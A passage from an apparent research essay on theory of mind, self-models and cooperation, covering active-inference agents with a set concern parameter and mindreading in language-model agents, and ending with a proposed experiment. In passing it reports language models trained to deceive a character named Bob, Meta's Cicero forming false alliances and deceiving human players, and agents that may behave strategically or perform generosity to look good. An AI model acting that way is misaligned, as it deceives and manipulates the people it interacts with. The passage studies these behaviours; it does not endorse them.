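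In one check, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. All three models got this right every time before the training, and afterwards only CalmeRys made any mistakes, scoring 95%. So the models could keep track of Bob's beliefs both while they were deceiving him and after they had mostly stopped.

It's less clear what the models learned. A thief telling itself where to go will name the room with the valuable object. Training the model to represent the prompt about Bob the same way as the prompt about itself could simply have taught it to name that room, which counts as honesty in this story. A better test would have Bob ask for the cheap object, because a model that had learned only to name the room with the valuable one would then mislead him.

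Honesty also doesn't show that the model cares about anyone, since telling a burglar where the valuables are is honest too. Treating others like oneself can go wrong when they want different things, as it did for the widower who dreaded his friend's visits.

### Setting how much an agent cares

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated prediction from concern in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* by making concern a number they could set. The theory of active inference describes perception and action as ways of reducing uncertainty and reaching preferred outcomes. In these simulations, it mostly means that agents choose actions by their expected payoffs.

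Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. If both cooperated, each earned 3, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Each agent rated an action by

(1 − *λ*) × *its own expected payoff* + *λ* × *its partner's expected payoff*

An agent with *λ* = 0 is completely selfish, and one with *λ* = 1 considers only its partner. We can work out from the payoffs how much concern cooperation takes. If the partner is going to cooperate, cooperating costs an agent 2 (it earns 3, not 5) and gives its partner 3 more. So it cooperates when

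3*λ* > 2(1 − *λ*), which means *λ* > 0.4

If the partner is going to defect, cooperating costs the agent only 1 and gives the partner 4 more, so the threshold is 0.2. An agent with *λ* above 0.4 should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does. The simulated agents sometimes chose the lower-rated action, so cooperation increased gradually around these thresholds. When both partners had the same *λ*, they behaved like this:

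| *λ* of both agents | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 99% |

The researchers then gave some selfish agents a more powerful way to predict their partners, which was to learn from each move how cooperative and how responsive the partner was. Two of these agents never both cooperated in the same round, while two agents with the same predictive ability and a *λ* of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

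This comparison barely tests whether better prediction leads to cooperation, because the agents considered only the current round, in which a selfish player always earns more by defecting.

Planning ahead can change this. In another simulation, an agent with a *λ* of 0.3 played against a partner that copied its previous move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round, and 95% of the time when it planned two rounds ahead, because it could predict that its partner would cooperate in return. Planning made little difference against partners that didn't respond to its moves. So intelligence can make an agent more cooperative without making it care more about others, as long as the agent benefits from cooperating.

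Concern left agents open to exploitation in these simulations. An agent with a *λ* of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner, earning nothing while the partner earned 5 a round. In one test, it predicted its partner's defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway, because its *λ* was fixed. The players that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built would have done better, since they stop caring about anyone who seems not to share their motive. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting *λ* change in a similar way, but haven't yet done it.

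None of this directly contradicts Graziano. In these terms, he claims that the right self-model would raise *λ*, but Albarracin and colleagues set *λ* by hand.

### Mindreading in language models

Large language models can do far more than these small networks, and researchers have given them many tests of mindreading, but the results are hard to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews criticism that high scores may overstate this ability because the test questions may have appeared in the models' training text. It also casts doubt on whether a test that works for people is valid for a system that perceives the world so differently.

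*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites studies in which agents built on language models communicated and coordinated better when researchers gave them an explicit ability to infer others' mental states. But reasoning about others in more steps didn't always help, so the paper investigates whether partners do better when they reason in the same number of steps. In the simulations by Devaine and colleagues, whether matching helped depended on how many steps the partners used.

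Mindreading can also help agents compete. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports behaviour resembling mindreading in language-model agents that play poker. Carauleanu and colleagues mention that Cicero, which Meta built to cooperate and negotiate in the strategy game Diplomacy, formed false alliances and deceived human players. They don't say how much of this depended on mindreading, but a false alliance works only if the other player believes it is real.

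*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes mindreading as important for collaboration, including among groups of AI agents, but notes that agents that are better at it can also behave more strategically. It warns that such agents may be more likely to behave in ways nobody specified once they act on their own in the real world. It also reports that agents in negotiations often fail to work out when to use mindreading and fall back on poor strategies. An agent that behaves honestly may therefore not have thought of a way to cheat.

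These studies can't show whether mindreading helps more with cooperation or with competition, because they use different models and different tasks. As with the chimpanzees, a fair comparison would change only the agents' interests.

### The same self-model under three kinds of reward

Farrell and colleagues' colouring task could provide that comparison. Researchers could train pairs of networks, with and without schemas, under three rules:

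- **Shared reward.** Both networks receive the same points, as in the original experiment.
- **Mixed reward.** Each earns points for its own new pixels, and overlaps reduce both scores. The networks want to avoid each other, but each also wants more of the picture.
- **Opposed reward.** One network earns a point for every overlap and the other loses one, as when Nina and Omar were rivals.

If the schema mostly makes a network easier for others to predict, it should help under the shared rule and hurt at least the network trying to escape under the opposed one. If it mostly makes a network better at predicting others, it should help under all three rules. In neither case would the schema have made the network prosocial. The researchers should also include networks that predict their attention but can't switch any of it off, to separate the effects of the schema's two parts.

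To find out whether a self-model produces concern, they would need to give the networks a chance to be generous. Once training was over, a network could choose whether to give up 1 point so that a partner it would never meet again received *b* points. If it weighs payoffs as Albarracin's agents do, it gives when

*λb* > 1 − *λ*, which means *λ* > 1/(1 + *b*)

A network that gives when *b* is 9 but not when *b* is 3 therefore has a *λ* between 0.1 and 0.25, so researchers could measure a network's concern instead of setting it. Because training under a shared reward might teach any network to give, they would need to compare networks with and without a schema that learned under the same rule. If the networks with a schema had a higher *λ* even after training under mixed or opposed rewards, that would be the first direct support for step 4. If they had the same *λ* and only better scores, the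 schema would have improved their skill but not their concern.

The small networks that Farrell and colleagues used may be too simple to develop anything like concern, so a negative result with them wouldn't show that larger systems can't develop it. The same test on a language model would need more care, because a model trained on descriptions of generosity experiments may give in order to look good.

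A variation could also test the evolutionary steps of the argument. Researchers could start with a population in which half the networks had a schema, and copy the higher-scoring networks into the next generation. If the schema spread under shared rewards and disappeared under opposed ones, this would show that cooperation can favour this kind of self-model when competition doesn't, as step 3 requires. If it spread under both, or even among networks that coloured alone, its spread in our ancestors would be weak evidence that they were cooperating.
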